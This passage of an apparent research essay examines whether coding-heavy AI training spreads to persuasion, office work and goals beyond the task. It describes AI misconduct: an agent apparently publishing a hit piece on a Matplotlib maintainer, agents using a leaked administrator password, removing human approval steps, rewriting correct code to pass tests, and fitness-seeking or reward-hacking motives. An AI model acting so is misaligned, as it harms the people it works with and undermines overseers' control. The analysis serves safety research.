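A model may also be able to handle people well and yet not do so by default. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a set of small social dilemmas to measure this. A friend has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it was. A person who wants to be both honest and kind will often say something like "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues fitted the models' choices to an existing formula for polite speech, which treats the value of a remark as a weighted sum:

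Value = (weight × information) + (weight × kindness) + (weight × impression of the speaker)

The reasoning versions of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more weight to information than to kindness. But when instructed to be kind or informative, the models shifted their choices predictably, and more sharply than people do. A coding assistant might therefore be blunt most of the time but still capable of tact when asked.

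Murthy and colleagues also followed open models through training on human or synthetic preferences. The starting model and its pretraining data seemed to affect the final balance more than the feedback data or algorithm did. The models weren't being trained on code, but the result fits with the idea that much of a model's social character survives post-training.

### Changing people's minds

The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments with 6,923 participants in total, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). People in the UK rated how far they agreed with a policy position, from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an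 AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human opponents were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the table, "shift" is how many points the humans moved people relative to the comparison group, and "AI's lead" is how many points further the AI moved them.

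| Human persuaders | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

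In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the comparison group, while canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years raised them by 6.6 pence.

None of the six AI models in these experiments was a coding specialist. But their developers compete hard on coding, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistently persuasive of them, comes from Anthropic, which decided early to concentrate on programmers and business customers. Any training Anthropic did to serve those customers didn't leave the model unable to persuade. The result doesn't show that coding practice helped, because Anthropic also trains its models on many other things, and the experimenters gave every model a persuasion strategy that had worked in earlier research.

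The AI seems to have won mainly by saying a great deal quickly. It wrote 294 words per message almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 and took around a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, which still left it as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. Its factual claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across the different groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims closely tracked how far people's views moved. Saying a lot quickly depends more on broad knowledge and fluent writing than on a fine sense of the other person. Coding-heavy training gives a model no obvious reason to lose that knowledge or fluency.

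*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gives a little more support to optimism about coding systems. It covered 17 models and 76,977 people. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, more than the gain the study predicted from making a model a hundred times larger. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less than post-training or a simple instruction to argue with information. So post-training can change persuasiveness quite a lot, which supports the claim that training on coding is safer than training on persuasion.

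The 2025 study also found that when post-training made models more persuasive, it made them less accurate. Training against a test suite doesn't reward a model for a convincing falsehood if its code still fails the tests.

### Comparing a coding model with its general sibling

Several developers sell a coding version of a model alongside a general one, as OpenAI does with its Codex line. Both could be given the same social tests, but the results would be hard to interpret because the two versions might differ in size, in the amount of code in their pretraining data, or in how much conversational training they received afterwards. The coding version may also have default instructions to be brief, which alone could account for a large gap. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, limiting the length and speed of a general model's messages reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points without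 any change to its weights. A fair comparison would at least equalise the instructions, message length and response time.

Testing one model before and after its coding training would be better still. *Can One Domain Help Others?* comes close, but it tracks only mathematics, coding and puzzles. Mehta and colleagues also compared a model before and after coding training, but the gains they reported were all on coding benchmarks. Adding persuasion and theory-of-mind tests to a run like theirs would cost little compared with the training itself, and would address the question much more directly than any comparison between products.

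### The agent and the Matplotlib maintainer

An incident from February 2026 has become a popular example of a coding agent behaving socially. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, recounts that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to the library in response to an issue marked as suitable for beginners. The code was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the request because the issue was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account responded with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name.

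The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping", claiming that nothing was wrong with the code and that he had rejected it because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome. This was a recognisable version of his reason with a hostile motive added, in a style familiar from online feuds. Pretraining data must contain thousands of similar posts. If a model wrote this one, a model doing a coding job could still draw on such posts to pressure a particular person.

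The account, the rejected request and the post are all well documented, but the public record leaves some doubt about whether an AI agent wrote the post on its own. Willison concluded that the account was running on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and was autonomous enough to publish the post itself. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* more cautiously calls it an "alleged AI agent". It notes that a lot of the activity on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, clearly came from humans pretending to be AIs. The GitHub exchange alone can't show whether the account's owner asked for the attack, edited it or knew nothing about it until later.

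Ars Technica's coverage included quotes that Shambaugh had never written. In a follow-up to his blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he guessed that the reporters had used a chatbot that couldn't open his site and made up plausible quotes instead. Ars Technica then admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes.

Even if the agent acted entirely alone, one post is weak evidence about what coding training does. It shows that the model could write such an attack, as one would expect of a pretrained model. We can't tell whether training on code made the attack more likely, because nobody ran the same agent with a model that had less of that training.

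### From conversation to power

Sceptics about AI risk can accept all of this and still deny that it matters much, because winning a 14-minute chat about policy is very different from winning an election or running a ministry. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes being challenged on a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out to him that, by this definition, the world's most powerful leaders would be its most intelligent people, and Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence is defined more narrowly, as skill with abstract concepts, then showing that a highly intelligent system will gain power requires a separate argument, because power also depends on trust, institutions, timing and willingness to take risks.

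Another reason for this doubt is evolutionary. Persuasion has long affected human survival and reproduction, while writing software has not, so people may be closer to the limit of what is possible in persuasion than in programming. An AI could then be far better than any human at code but only somewhat better at politics.

Hackenburg and colleagues' own results give the sceptic some support. When they contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. After four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. The participants were paid to talk to a stranger, and most people won't spend a quarter of an hour talking to a political chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that access to an audience often matters more than how persuasive each message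 is.

On the other hand, an AI can hold a vast number of conversations at once and repeat them as often as people will talk to it, which no canvasser can do. Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future research whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. An AI might also gain influence through a human ally who already has the trust and standing it lacks, and then it would need to persuade only that person.

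A coding agent's most important audience is probably its reviewers. To get a change accepted, the agent has to convince one or two people in writing that the change is safe, and it can produce a long, detailed explanation in seconds. AI did best against the debaters under similar conditions. The participants in that study were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and knowing more about the issue protected them only slightly from the AI's advantage. Unlike those participants, a reviewer can ignore the explanation and run the code.

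## How far do skills learned on software tasks carry to other work?

Much ordinary office work consists of finding the right documents, combining figures from several systems and getting every detail of a request right. Training on code could help a model do this by improving habits that are useful in any long task, or by making it better at operating the software that offices use. It could also make no difference, if the model only learns tricks that suit repositories and test suites. There is fairly good evidence that coding practice improves a model's habits in command-line work, and some reason to expect those habits to carry over to other work. There is little evidence that it teaches a model law, finance or medicine.

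### What changed after 1,700 coding tasks

The training that Mehta and colleagues reported in October 2026 was modest. Kimi K2.7 Code went through the 1,700 tasks about once, and the training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model solved on each of the six benchmarks before and after training, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain in percentage points.

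| Benchmark | What it asks for | Before | After | Interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixes to existing projects | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | New features in existing projects | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder, longer command-line tasks | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
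| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems, built over hours | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, but the pooled results show a gain of about 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11. This pooling counts the two latest Terminal-Bench versions once. Four of the benchmarks came out after Surge AI had collected its training tasks, so their questions can't have leaked into the training set. The model also took fewer steps, with its median attempt on DeepSWE falling from 150 to 98.

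The evidence is weaker on whether the improvement carries over to a new setting. A coding agent needs a harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Two of the benchmarks used harnesses that were not used in the model's training, and its score rose by more than 14 points on both. One was SWE-Marathon, where a task might be to build a clone of a commercial product, a larger job than any in training. But the model solved only one of the 20 tasks before training and five after, so the gain rests on four tasks. The other was Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the researchers took the "before" score from a published source instead of running the test themselves.

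The trained model was also run only once on each benchmark, and scores vary between runs. The paper's own DeepSWE run of the original model scored 26.5 per cent, while the public leaderboard lists the same model at 31.0 per cent with the same harness.

Most of the original model's failures were near misses. Of its 83 failed DeepSWE attempts, 84 per cent broke nothing that already worked, and the median failure passed 86 per cent of the tests for the new feature. Since the benchmark gives no credit for a near miss, a small gain in reliability can raise the score a lot. If a feature has 20 requirements and the model meets each one, independently, 97 per cent of the time, it will meet all 20 in 54 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per requirement, it will succeed in 82 per cent of attempts.

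To see what had changed, Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts at the same task, concentrating on tasks that only the trained model had solved. They found that the original model failed in four ways:

- It lost requirements. In the task with 20 requirements, it built nearly the whole feature but put the two functions outside their component, and so failed 16 of 137 tests.
- It tested too narrowly. One task asked for default values in both named and unnamed functions. The model's code handled only unnamed ones, and so did every test it wrote.
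- It broke things without noticing. When the task was to stop web pages from shifting as they loaded while keeping their visible elements, it deleted two components and judged the deletion harmless.
- It checked its work against its own mistakes. It treated a two-dimensional equation as one-dimensional, then tested its solver on data that rested on the same assumption.

On the same tasks, the trained model avoided these failures. For the equation, it chose a solution first and worked backwards to the input that would produce it, which gave it an independent check. In another task, it had to write a decompressor without any tool for making compressed files, so it wrote a compressor first.

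Mehta and colleagues conclude that the original model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and that what transferred was "a way of finishing work". This fits the examples well, since the training set had no tasks about equation solvers or compressors. But the pairs can't show how often each kind of failure occurs or how much less common it became, because when one attempt fails and the other passes, the passing attempt must have avoided whatever made the other fail.

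All six benchmarks consist of coding or command-line work. Some cover broader subjects, such as science, hardware and media in Terminal-Bench 3, but none tests whether the model can plan a budget or review a contract. Surge AI also sells training data and built the training tasks itself, so it has a commercial interest in finding that a small set of expert-written tasks has broad effects.

### Office work that improved coding

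In August 2026, the same group had published a test of transfer in the opposite direction, from office work to software engineering. For *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained another open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None was a software-engineering task, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. The 5.8-point gain was slightly larger than Kimi's later gain from coding tasks, though Kimi started from a much higher score.

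Ritchie and colleagues explain the gain by "goal-directed execution", their term for the ability to keep a long task on track while working through its parts. The term describes how a model works within a task, which leaves open whether such persistence amounts to having goals. They divide it into four abilities:

- Goal formation means choosing the right next target, given the overall request and what the model has found so far.
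- State construction means gathering the relevant information, combining it and not losing it.
- Goal stability means holding on to the overall requirements while fixing a local problem.
- Verification means working out what evidence would show that the work is done, and then getting that evidence.

Goal stability is easy to see in both coding and other work. In a course-planning task, every course had to be at second-year level. The original model noted this requirement and correctly excluded STAT1010. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it chose STAT1010 anyway and wrote that every course met the requirement. In a coding task, the same model wrote a parser that correctly preserved certain control characters, then found an old test written for the previous behaviour and changed its correct code to make the test pass. The trained model made neither mistake.

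Across SWE-Bench Pro as a whole, the model also ran a formal test in 73.3 per cent of attempts, up from 37.5 per cent, and its average change to a project shrank from about 416 added lines to 112. Shorter changes aren't always better, but more testing is what one would expect if the model had learned to verify its work more often.

However, some of the office tasks involved terminals and command-line work, which made them closer to software than they sound. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) discloses this and reports a smaller gain of 2.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2 for the same trained model. It also discloses a minimum reward for effort. An attempt that met one of ten criteria would normally have earned 0.1, but it could earn 0.4 by making at least six tool calls, using several different tools and ending normally. Some of the improvement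 may therefore come from the model giving up less often. The reward did not directly encourage running tests, so effort alone is a less natural explanation for the change in testing.

Another complication is that the model first learned to copy 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, so it may have picked up Kimi's general working habits, including any acquired from code. Ritchie and colleagues did only one full training run and call their causal explanation a hypothesis. The resemblance between their four abilities and the four failures in the coding experiment is also weaker support than it looks, because the coding paper's three authors all worked on the office paper too.

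If the explanation is right and office and coding tasks exercise the same few abilities, practice at either should help with the other. In that case, the office result is encouraging for anyone who expects coding skill to spread. But coding tasks might teach these abilities in a form that works only for software. Many repositories come with tests, so a model could learn to verify its work by running them, which it couldn't do with a budget. A coding agent can also do nearly everything through one command line, while the office tasks covered 27 categories and many different tools, so a trick that suited one spreadsheet program was of little use in the rest.

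Surge AI could have tested whether the coding-trained Kimi's new habits carried over to ordinary office work by running the model on Toolathlon and τ²-Bench. Toolathlon requires long sequences of work across many tools, and τ²-Bench covers customer service for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks. Surge AI's office-trained model had gained 9.6 points on the first and 5.3 on the second. The October paper reports results only for the six coding and command-line benchmarks and states that no others were evaluated.

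### From code to law, medicine and tables

Other researchers have tested directly whether code training helps in other subjects, with less encouraging results. For *Breaking Barriers* (2025), Hu, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a small reasoning model on 40,000 questions each. One copy practised mathematics, another coding, and the third subjects that depend more on knowledge and interpretation. Gains carried over between coding and mathematics, but not from either to questions about law, finance and medicine. Training on the knowledge questions did help with mathematics and code.

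Hu and colleagues attribute this to differences in the reasoning each subject requires. Solutions in mathematics and code follow exact rules, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document. The pattern held when they changed the training algorithm, doubled the length of training and used a different starting model. The pattern also makes the inference from the Surge AI office experiment riskier, because here too the less formal work helped with code, but code did not help with the less formal work.

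The same researchers examined 18 models that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects. One coding model with seven billion parameters gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it. This is some of the best evidence that specializing in coding can narrow a model's competence, although developers of large commercial models usually mix in other training.

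Some of these losses may be less serious than they look. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, code training lowered a base model's mathematics scores, but formatting seems to explain at least part of the drop. The model had picked up the rigid structure of its coding data and no longer presented other answers in a form that the marking program could read. Formatting probably explains some of the gains as well. The same model's score on a set of logic-grid puzzles rose from 0.3 to 31 per cent, which is about what the instruction-following version scored before any code training.

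That sibling is the better guide to commercial systems because both have learned to follow instructions. After training on code, it improved on four of the five tests outside coding. Its score rose from 69 to 72 per cent on a standard mathematics test and from 10 to 18 per cent on truth-teller puzzles. Another gain, on a 30-question mathematics competition, amounted to one more correct answer.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of task, with 3,000 training examples from each. The model improved readily at mathematics, code and science when it trained on other tasks. It improved little at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting what a program does without running it unless it practised those tasks directly. Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the difference.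 Almost any reinforcement learning seems to bring out a model's knowledge of subjects it has already read a lot about, but it needs direct practice in the others.

This is a mixed result for coding-heavy training. Of the six domains, working with tables is the closest to office work, and training in other domains improved it little. Even predicting a program's behaviour, which is a task about code, needed its own training. But pretraining includes a great deal of text about business, law and medicine, so models may already have many skills in these fields that coding practice could bring out.

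These studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and their tests are mostly short, self-contained problems. Such problems give a model little opportunity to overlook one of many requirements or forget to reconcile two spreadsheets, so the tests would largely fail to measure the habits that Mehta and colleagues saw in their coding run. They are better evidence about knowledge and reasoning. Practising code doesn't teach a model medicine, so a coding agent's medical competence has to come from somewhere else.

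### What two tasks need to have in common

Skills transfer unevenly even within software. In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on successful attempts at various programming tasks, using supervised fine-tuning, the method more prone to forgetting. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 491 examples of resolving reported issues raised its success rate at that task from 7.0 to 20.6 per cent but lowered its success rate at writing tests from 9.0 to 2.8 per cent. A second collection of issue-fixing examples also made the model worse at writing tests, while a third made it slightly better.

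Xie and colleagues got broader gains from simpler exercises. In one, the model reads a short description of a function, finds that function among nearly 3,000 others in a repository, and writes a comment there. Training on this and three similar exercises raised the model's scores on three larger jobs that it had not practised:

| Job | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing issues | 7.0 | 32.4 |
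| Writing tests | 9.0 | 16.9 |
| Building a library | 8.3 | 13.5 |

Xie and colleagues' explanation is that the exercises and the larger jobs share most of their steps. Around 70 per cent of an agent's actions in the larger jobs are reasoning, exploring the repository and writing the solution, and the agent explores with much the same few commands each time. Further experiments supported this. When the model still searched for the function but put its plan in a message instead of editing the file, most of the benefit for fixing issues disappeared. Practice on single-file programming puzzles also did little for work in a large repository, even when the researchers placed each puzzle inside a dummy repository.

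If shared steps matter this much, the labels "coding" and "office work" are poor guides to whether skill will carry from one task to another. Searching 400 contracts for an outdated clause and correcting it wherever it appears is quite similar to changing a function throughout a large project, but calming an angry supplier on the phone has almost nothing in common with either.

### An office task done with code

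Agents can also use code to do many jobs that aren't about software. Many services have an application programming interface (API), a documented set of requests that other programs can send to them. An agent that can write and run programs can use these APIs to read a calendar, issue an invoice or order stock without separate training on each service, if it has the documentation and permission.

Some benchmarks have agents do work other than software engineering by writing code or using a command line. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) uses AppWorld, in which agents complete tasks across nine simulated apps by writing Python. The 46 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) include work in medicine, climate science and chip design, and the agent normally does each one in a single command-line session.

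Ritchie and colleagues describe an office task that shows what code can and cannot do. An agent has to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which ones to renew, renegotiate or cancel. A coding agent could do much of this with short programs. One would read the finance department's workbook and convert yearly prices to monthly ones, and another would check each service for recent logins. If a design tool costs £6,000 a year for 50 people, or £10 per person per month, but only five people used it last month, the company is paying £100 a month per active user, and the agent would put the tool at the top of the list for cancellation.

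The advice could be wrong even if the programs ran perfectly. The contract might renew automatically next week, a deadline the agent lost when it converted everything to monthly prices. Most of the tool's activity might come from service accounts, which are logins used by other programs, so cancelling the tool would break something the company depends on. Employees might also have bought other subscriptions on their own cards, which wouldn't appear in the workbook. Ritchie and colleagues give versions of all these problems as examples of failures in goal-directed execution.

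Cancelling a tool without checking what depends on it is much like deleting a function without searching for the code that calls it. Coding-heavy training can penalise careless deletion severely. In the October experiment, the model received no reward if it broke even one test for existing behaviour. If the habit of looking for dependents carries over, the agent will check the service accounts before it recommends anything. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

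Coding practice helps less with other parts of the job. The agent might need to judge how large a discount the supplier would accept, or know that the law requires the company to keep certain records that the tool holds. It would not have learned either from software tests. Some services have no API, so the agent would have to operate them through the screen or ask a colleague to export the data.

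An agent that can complete most of this review is not narrow in the way AlphaGo was, but its competence is probably uneven. It is probably strongest in work that is done through software and has results it can check. In work further from code, its competence depends mostly on pretraining and on any other training its developer gave it.

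## Does learning to finish long software tasks create goals beyond the task?

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to make a build pass. A build turns source code into a working program, and it passes if every step finishes without an error. This one stops halfway because it needs a package from a private server, and the server rejects the agent's password. To finish the build, the agent now has a subgoal of getting access to the package. It could ask the engineer for permission, avoid the need for access by using a public package instead, or use an administrator's password that someone left in a configuration file.

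So far the subgoal belongs to the task and ends when the build passes. It would have to change a good deal to become a world-directed goal, meaning a goal about the world outside the assigned task that the agent holds across tasks. It would have to persist, so that the agent creates a permanent account for itself after the build passes. It would have to spread to other work, so that the agent looks for extra access while correcting a spelling mistake. It would also have to override instructions, so that the agent continues after the engineer tells it to stop.

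Training can easily reward the original subgoal. Suppose the same situation comes up in reinforcement learning. In two of eight attempts, the model finds the administrator's password and passes the tests. In the other six, it stops and reports the problem, but nobody is there to reply. The two successful attempts earn 1 and the six honest ones earn 0. The scoring method that Mehta and colleagues used would convert these rewards to values of about +1.7 and −0.6. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to search for passwords and less likely to report the problem.

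An AI system gets no reward for keeping a password after a task ends, because the developer deletes the sandbox. This is the main reason to expect its goals to stay limited to the task. There are several arguments that they will spread anyway. The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning can produce a motive that carries over from task to task, but that the motive is to get a high score rather than to gain power or resources.

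### Soares's argument from hard research

Nate Soares argues in detail that training for hard research instils dangerous subgoals. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, summarised the argument in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* after a long exchange with him, and Soares reviewed the summary.

To find where they disagreed, the two men imagined an unusually gentle training procedure. A developer takes a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and uses about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as an alignment researcher named Alice would. They agreed that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe.

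Soares still expects trouble. At first the model can predict Alice from simple patterns, such as her habit of examining one neuron in a network and then moving on to another. Those patterns stop working once she has examined every neuron and has to decide what to do next. To predict her then, Soares thinks, the model needs more general habits, such as identifying the purpose of the work, removing obstacles, and gaining knowledge and options that would help with almost any aim. Without them it would act aimlessly, perhaps examining the first neuron again, and would be useless for research.

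Soares also expects restraint to be harder to learn than these habits, because pretraining text is full of people pursuing goals, and a system that pursues goals badly can detect its lack of progress. Examples that test someone's restraint are rarer. Alice doesn't murder strangers to fund her research, but neither would someone who secretly wanted to conquer the world, because it would be a bad plan. Her behaviour therefore doesn't force the model to learn that she has scruples. Soares was about 85 per cent confident in this view.

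Karnofsky gave the danger a lower probability, partly because he thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI not to do egregiously awful things. He could also imagine an AI that did excellent research but remained dumb in many ways and lacked the kind of reflection that might lead it to revise its aims. This fitted his own understanding of creative work. He believed, though not at all confidently, that several machine learning researchers had understood Soares's intuition and rejected it. He accepted that someone who had thought about the matter in far more detail might reasonably be about 70 per cent confident that Soares was right.

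Neither man had much evidence. Soares said his confidence came largely from imagining how training runs would go. But they named results that should change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should become less worried if AIs trained by roughly the methods of the time made real contributions to alignment research while still seeming silly in many important ways. Karnofsky himself would become more worried if AIs were often the lead authors of good scientific papers but produced no alignment research of similar quality.

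Coding-heavy training is riskier in one respect than the procedure Karnofsky and Soares imagined, because it rewards outcomes instead of imitation. They agreed that developers who use mostly outcome-based training to push AIs into ever more creative work, beyond what humans can do, are pushing them towards convergent instrumental subgoals. Such training would probably also teach an AI to avoid only the dangerous acts that an overseer could catch. Karnofsky's relative optimism was about gentler methods. On the other hand, most software tasks have a familiar kind of solution, while Soares's argument is about work that goes far beyond anything in the training data.

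A commenter on the post described the habit of mind that Soares seems to mean, and guessed that engineers know it too. When an approach fails, you ask why you wanted it and how else you could get the same benefit. The blocked agent does this harmlessly when it swaps the private package for a public one. The commenter worried that an AI would ask the same question about its main goals and look for loopholes. In coding, an agent might ask why it wanted correct code, answer that correct code makes the tests pass, and find another way to make them pass.

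### Wanting, as seen from outside

Soares's November 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, gives a shorter argument that applies more directly to long software tasks. By his definition, an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. We might say that a blender wants to blend apples, for example, if it spat out oranges and crawled to the pantry to load itself with apples. Long real-world tasks are full of surprises, so an AI has to keep returning to its target to succeed at them. Soares regards the ability to succeed at such tasks and this kind of wanting as more or less the same thing.

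He adds that the target may not be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want things like good food, warmth and the admiration of friends, and they later invented birth control. An AI could similarly acquire various wants that were merely correlated with success in training. If it had also become very good at getting past obstacles, it might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

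By this definition, an agent that works its way around a missing permission already wants the build to pass, but its aims can still be narrow. Critics of the post pointed out that a language model connected to tools can overcome obstacles to whatever its user has asked for, and that the user can change its target by typing a new request. Even a reviewer who accepted the link between ability and wanting suggested, for example, that an AI might want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and might choose integrity whenever the two conflict.

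The definition does help identify which goal might last. A coding model receives thousands of different requests in training, so no particular build or bug could be its target throughout. The only outcome all its tasks share is a high score.

### Indifference to human control

A stronger hypothesis from online discussions of alignment is that a model's alignment depends mostly on whichever part of its training gave it its capabilities. Its proponents compare training a model to raising a child. Making a pupil write "I won't do X" a hundred times usually achieves nothing, and a single ethics class achieves little, but a child who attends a Catholic school, goes to church and constantly hears about Catholic morality is fairly likely to become a committed Catholic. On this view, if a model learns to pursue long tasks through reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, that training also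 forms the habits that keep it working on them, and a little separate alignment training would achieve as little as the ethics class.

This is plausible for working habits, since Surge AI's office and coding experiments also suggest that models carry those from one kind of task to another. It is more doubtful for values. Pretraining arguably contributes more to a model's capabilities than reinforcement learning does, because a model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reinforce. A small amount of narrow training can also sometimes change a model's behavior broadly. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on something like insecure code leads to harmful behavior elsewhere. Another participant in the discussion thought that the training most similar to the model's eventual job would matter most. Neither short coding tasks nor exercises in resisting temptation are very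 similar to the job of a model that will one day manage a huge number of copies of itself.

Another reply concerns a problem that better grading would not solve. Even if the graders never made a mistake and the model never cheated, the model could still acquire drives related to coding that take no account of whether people remain in control. Fixing a bug in a sandbox never affects people's control, so training would not teach the model to protect or undermine it. If the model's later work did affect people's control, the model might continue to disregard it.

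Indifference to oversight is different from wanting power. A company might ask an agent to speed up its software releases when most of the delay comes from waiting for a manager to approve each one. An indifferent agent might remove the approval step because it is slow. It would have no reason to resist if someone restored the step, and a clear instruction to keep it would probably have prevented the removal. An agent that wanted power might remove the step even if it caused no delay, and would have a reason to hide what it had done.

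Indifference should therefore be easier to correct, since developers can make preserving human control part of the task. But they have to notice when a task could reduce that control. If thousands of indifferent agents each removed a slow approval step, people could lose a lot of control even though no agent intended it.

### What else the system might end up wanting

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) considers a wider range of outcomes for Agent-3, a fictional AI that can do all the work of a human research engineer. Agent-3 has learned mainly from automatically scored tasks, including video games, mathematics, coding and other computer work, with a small amount of alignment training. Kokotajlo and two colleagues, Thomas and Eli, each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in its behaviour. The estimates add up to more than 100 per cent because one system can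 have several goals.

| Goal | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the developer's written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Doing what the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of those rules or intentions | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting reinforced or scoring highly | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Stand-ins for reward, including power and resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else, such as a role learned from fiction | 50% | 90% | 50% |

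These are guesses, and Kokotajlo describes the group as extremely uncertain. Their estimates for reward-seeking range from 5 to 50 per cent, even though they were imagining the same system. They agreed more closely that Agent-3 would follow different goals in different circumstances, which all three thought at least 80 per cent likely. For example, it might obey its written rules when they plainly forbid something and seek reward the rest of the time. A coding agent like that could refuse to help with a crime but still cheat on a test suite.

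A "stand-in" is something that occurred together with reward during training. Kokotajlo illustrates this with a small neural network trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When researchers later put it elsewhere, the network went past it to the top right corner.

The forecast also describes how a subgoal could persist beyond its task. At first, a model gathers information and resources because it reasons that they will help with the job. This reasoning uses computation and sometimes interferes with the work, so training gradually removes it and leaves the habit. The blocked agent would then start every job by looking for passwords, whether or not it needed them.

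This gives a reason, missing from the local-goals argument, why training would favour a habit broader than any one task. But it applies only to subgoals that help in a large share of training tasks. Reading the relevant files and running the tests nearly always help. Extra access helps only if the sandboxes often restrict it, and money and allies are useless in a container that the developer will delete within hours. Coding-heavy training in sealed sandboxes should therefore instil curiosity and thoroughness much more readily than a drive to acquire resources. That could change if the model often lacks permissions in training tasks and is rewarded for working around the restrictions.

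### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places a model whose lasting goal is the score in a larger family of AIs whose motives centre on doing well in training and evaluation. One might want a high reward for the current episode, another might want the strongest reinforcement for its current action, and another might want to be the version the developer deploys. A rote trick, such as writing the expected answer to a faulty test directly into the code, doesn't count as fitness-seeking.

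The case for expecting fitness-seekers is that their goals are simple and useful throughout training. A schemer behaves well in training only to serve some distant goal, so it needs extra reasoning to decide when good behaviour no longer serves that goal. Training never requires this reasoning, so it might gradually disappear or never develop.

Many fitness-seekers would be easy to satisfy. If an AI wants only a high reward for its present task, the developer can give it one. Two copies of the model would have little reason to cooperate, because each would want reward for its own episode, and one could gain by reporting the other's misconduct. People would probably notice such an AI early, since it has no reason to wait for a better opportunity.

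Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which its author presents as speculative, nevertheless describes four ways in which these AIs could contribute to people losing control:

- They may do careless work wherever nobody can check it. Safety research is often harder to check than work that makes AI more capable, so it would suffer more.
- Their goals may change during use. One copy might adopt a more ambitious goal, perhaps because it receives a very ambitious task or because it reflects on what to want when there is no reward to seek. It could then pass the goal to other copies through shared notes or memory.
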